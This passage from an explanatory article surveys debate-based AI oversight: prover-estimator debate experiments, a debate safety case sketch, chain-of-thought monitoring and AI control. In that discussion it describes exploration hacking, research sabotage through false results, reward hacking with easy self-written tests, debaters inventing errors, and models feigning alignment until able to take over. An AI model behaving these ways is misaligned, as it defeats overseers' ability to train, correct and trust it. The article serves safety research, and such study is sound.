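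The proofs and the experiments also address different failures. Alice's impersonations and Bob's long critiques succeeded because the judge made systematic mistakes, which the theorems assume do not happen. The tricks that Kenton and colleagues describe do not include obfuscated arguments, which may appear only when arguments are much longer, or debaters much better at arguing, than in these experiments.

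### Prover-estimator debate with language models

Guan and Hou, two Harvard researchers, describe their June 2026 paper as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The main claim in each debate was that a given answer to a question about a long passage was correct. Stronger models stood in for the human judge.

The researchers updated the estimator at every training step and the prover at every fifth, because the theorem requires the estimator to adapt to the prover. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Larger versions, with three and eight billion parameters, did no better. The largest took four days to complete 120 steps.

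A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model shows what went wrong. The first sub-claim didn't represent the main claim, and the next was barely related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory don't reliably produce honest behaviour in training. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion. They write that the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much exploitation. All three models were small, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the protocol is flawed or the models lacked ability.

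The training also differed from the theorem, in which Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on whether each sub-claim was true, which gave it more information than the protocol would. The estimator still failed to learn, which is discouraging. But Guan and Hou kept the debates short and never constructed arguments with hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

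They propose a more gradual approach for future work. Researchers would first check that the judge's answers are consistent, then collect sub-claims that really support the main claim, then train the estimator alone, and only then train both players together. This would show which assumption fails, which was hard to tell in the first test because everything could fail at once.

### The assumptions beside the evidence

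| What the theorems assume | What experiments have found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is right on small questions | Untrained people were right about 75% of the time on single factual sentences, and model judges fell for long critiques | Whether people make systematic errors on the questions where debates end |
| Training reaches an equilibrium | Both players levelled off in the study by Kenton and colleagues, but neither clearly learned in Guan and Hou's | Whether the players missed better strategies |
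| Models can learn the honest strategy | Alice learned to solve more problems, while Bob learned to quibble | Whether training can produce an honest critic or estimator |
| Claims break into checkable, stable parts | Sub-claims drifted away from the main claim in Guan and Hou's debates | How many important arguments are stable |

The judge's errors matter a lot when a long debate ends in one small question. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, an argument can expose a liar in as few as 1 of every 64 debates. If the judge gets 1% of final questions wrong at random, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and the liar loses about 2.5%. If the judge gets 20% wrong, Alice loses 20% and the liar 20.9%, and it would take tens of thousands of debates to tell them apart. If the errors are systematic, running more debates won't help.

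The evidence on equilibrium comes from Kenton and colleagues, who matched players from different stages of training and found a plateau. They saw no clear sign that the players were cycling through the same strategies. But all the opponents came from the same training process, so a player that did well against them could still lose to a strategy that neither side had tried.

Alice learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, but training didn't stop Bob from inventing arithmetic errors when the researchers told him to mislead a weakened judge. Alice's accuracy still improved by a similar amount, so Bob's dishonesty didn't ruin the training signal in this case.

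Part of the difficulty is that Bob gets no reward for admitting that a solution is right. Allowing draws didn't help in preliminary runs. Prover-estimator debate may offer another remedy, because Bob can give a true claim a high probability instead of attacking it. Guan and Hou's estimator performed too poorly to show whether this works.

Stability has the least evidence of the four. It is a property of arguments, so researchers could study it without training any debaters. They could collect real arguments, such as ones about the design of an experiment, and calculate how many of an argument's parts would have to be wrong to overturn its conclusion. Without such a survey, nobody knows whether the theorem covers most of the questions that developers care about or only a few.

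### How a safety case could join them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might build one around debate. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute and includes Irving, who helped devise prover-estimator debate.

In a hypothetical scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

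The argument's four main claims are that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, that the error rate stays low while the agent is in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

People can't check the second claim directly because they can't verify many of the agent's answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process in which a judge considers every possible argument and objection. A developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, then argue separately that the process gives correct answers. The table shows what kind of support Buhl and colleagues offer for each step.

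| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Efficient debaters can reach an equilibrium | Proof |
| Training has settled down | Observation of training |
| It has settled on the best strategies | Weak theory, and no reliable test |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as the exhaustive process | Proof |
| Judges make few systematic errors | Experiments, many still to do |
| Small errors don't change the verdict | Nothing yet |
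| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training, plus evidence that it works as intended |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | The design of the data centre and its restrictions |

The most serious gap in the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would level off, and the developers might conclude that it was playing as well as it could. One possible test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. DeepMind's matches between earlier and later versions didn't include this extra training. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new methods for examining the model's internals.

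Debate also has structural weaknesses. An experienced researcher may know that a plan will fail without being able to explain why step by step, so some truths may be impossible to defend in debate. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could use the same term in different senses in different sub-claims. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

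The last two claims depend on the agent's work being *low-stakes*, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose that no single decision can cost more than *r* and that developers retrain the agent after every *k* decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned agent, is at most proportional to

*r* · *k* · √*T*

A hundred times as many decisions would then raise this limit only tenfold. But if one decision could be catastrophic, *r* would be so large that the limit would be meaningless.

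The finished research paper could do more harm than most single actions, so the developers would use it only if it survived several debates. If a false paper had an independent one-in-ten chance of surviving each debate, it would survive three debates once in a thousand attempts. But a trick that exploited a systematic weakness in the judge could work in all three, because the outcomes would no longer be independent.

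In their 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues describe a similar safety case based on incentives. They reason that if training rewards only good behaviour, a system that does well in training should be close to aligned. They concede that new situations are a problem for this argument, since good behaviour in training doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation. Buhl and colleagues address this by continuing to train the agent on new tasks as it works, but that is of little use when a single mistake could do serious harm. For such high-stakes work, they say, developers would need guarantees that the agent isn't merely pretending to be aligned.

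Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. They use the sketch to find out what evidence is missing, and suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as tests of the model's behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas much of the AI work justifies a system only after its developers have built it. The debate sketch partly avoids this fault because it covers both training and use, but it still concerns one hypothetical agent and lacks several pieces of evidence.

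### Where debate stands in the team's work

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that most of the team's effort on amplified oversight goes into experiments with debate, especially recently. The DeepMind study of debate training appeared the following month. Shah and Farquhar's example of theoretical work is prover-estimator debate. That theoretical work has continued, with Brown-Cohen co-writing two more theoretical papers in 2026.

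Amplified oversight is less prominent than it was in 2024, when the team listed it among its three "big bets". The 2026 highlights are work on readable chains of thought, Google's framework for managing severe risks, and technical planning. Shah and Farquhar say the team now concentrates more on getting safety measures into production. It used to avoid working on the alignment problems of current Gemini models because they seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now expects the AI systems that first accelerate AI research to be similar enough to today's models for progress on current problems to carry over.

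Shah described the same change in an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, stressing that he was speaking only for himself. He said that the team has plenty of ideas but that putting them into practice is harder, so it increasingly needs people who will "do the obvious thing and land it". He also said that companies are unlikely to use outside research that only improves understanding, unless it concerns a problem they care about a lot, though he still considers such research worth doing.

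Shah expects a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to remain useful for monitoring for about four or five years. In today's models, information can flow from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes, so the model has to write down at least some of its reasoning on hard problems. Models also tend to write in language people can read, because most of their ability comes from training on human text.

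Monitoring a system's chain of thought gives an overseer some of the system's reasons without a debate. But it works only while those reasons stay readable, and it doesn't by itself provide a training reward. In DeepMind's debate training, neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's private reasoning. Debate therefore doesn't depend on readable chains of thought, and it could become more valuable if they disappear.

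After chains of thought, Shah expects to rely on *AI control*, the monitoring and restricted permissions that make up the 2025 plan's second line of defence. He thinks DeepMind will probably use control in the medium term to argue that Gemini is safe inside the company. A safety case based on debate is therefore unlikely to be the company's main argument soon.

The team has also studied a way to prevent some reward hacking without detecting it. Suppose a model writes easy tests for its own code, then writes bad code that passes them. If developers reward the tests only for how useful they look in advance, and not for the code's later success, the model gains nothing by making them easy. The overseer still has to judge whether each step is likely to help. Shah suggested that debate could improve that judgement as one component of a larger training method.

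The team has shifted its emphasis towards whether methods work well enough in experiments, both in its work on debate and overall. This follows from the 2025 plan, under which the team prioritises methods that will be ready in time. Shah said the team usually plans three months to five years ahead and doesn't try to solve every problem of superintelligence in advance.

### The case against relying on either

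Critics can argue that idealised proofs reveal little about trained networks. A proof can show that honesty is the best strategy without showing that training will lead players to adopt it, and Guan and Hou's players did not learn to play honestly.

The best argument that the proofs matter in practice comes from DeepMind's experiment. Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob either to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both instructions, because the reward was the same. If rewards can override instructions so thoroughly, it matters a great deal which behaviour the rules reward, and the theorems address that question. They can also rule out a bad protocol before training. If obfuscation is the best strategy in a game, more training will only make the debaters better at it. But this argument supports only proofs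 about games that developers use, and DeepMind's published training runs haven't yet used the newer games.

The opposite objection is that researchers can learn little about stronger systems from tests without proofs. Shah partly agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that current models don't yet raise the problems that first worried him, such as arguments people can't follow. He also said that safety methods must work against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over.

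He replies that many of the underlying problems, including the difficulty of oversight, appear early enough for researchers to study them and improve their methods. Kenton and colleagues add that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, their experiment resembles the real situation more closely than it first appears, because its judge and debaters had similar designs and training. They acknowledge that people overseeing a superhuman AI could face quite different failures.

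This reply works for problems that grow gradually, but not for a system that deliberately waits. The debate theorems don't cover such a system either, because they assume that players try to win. A model that holds back during training breaks that assumption, which is why Buhl and colleagues treat this behavior, called exploration hacking, as a major gap.
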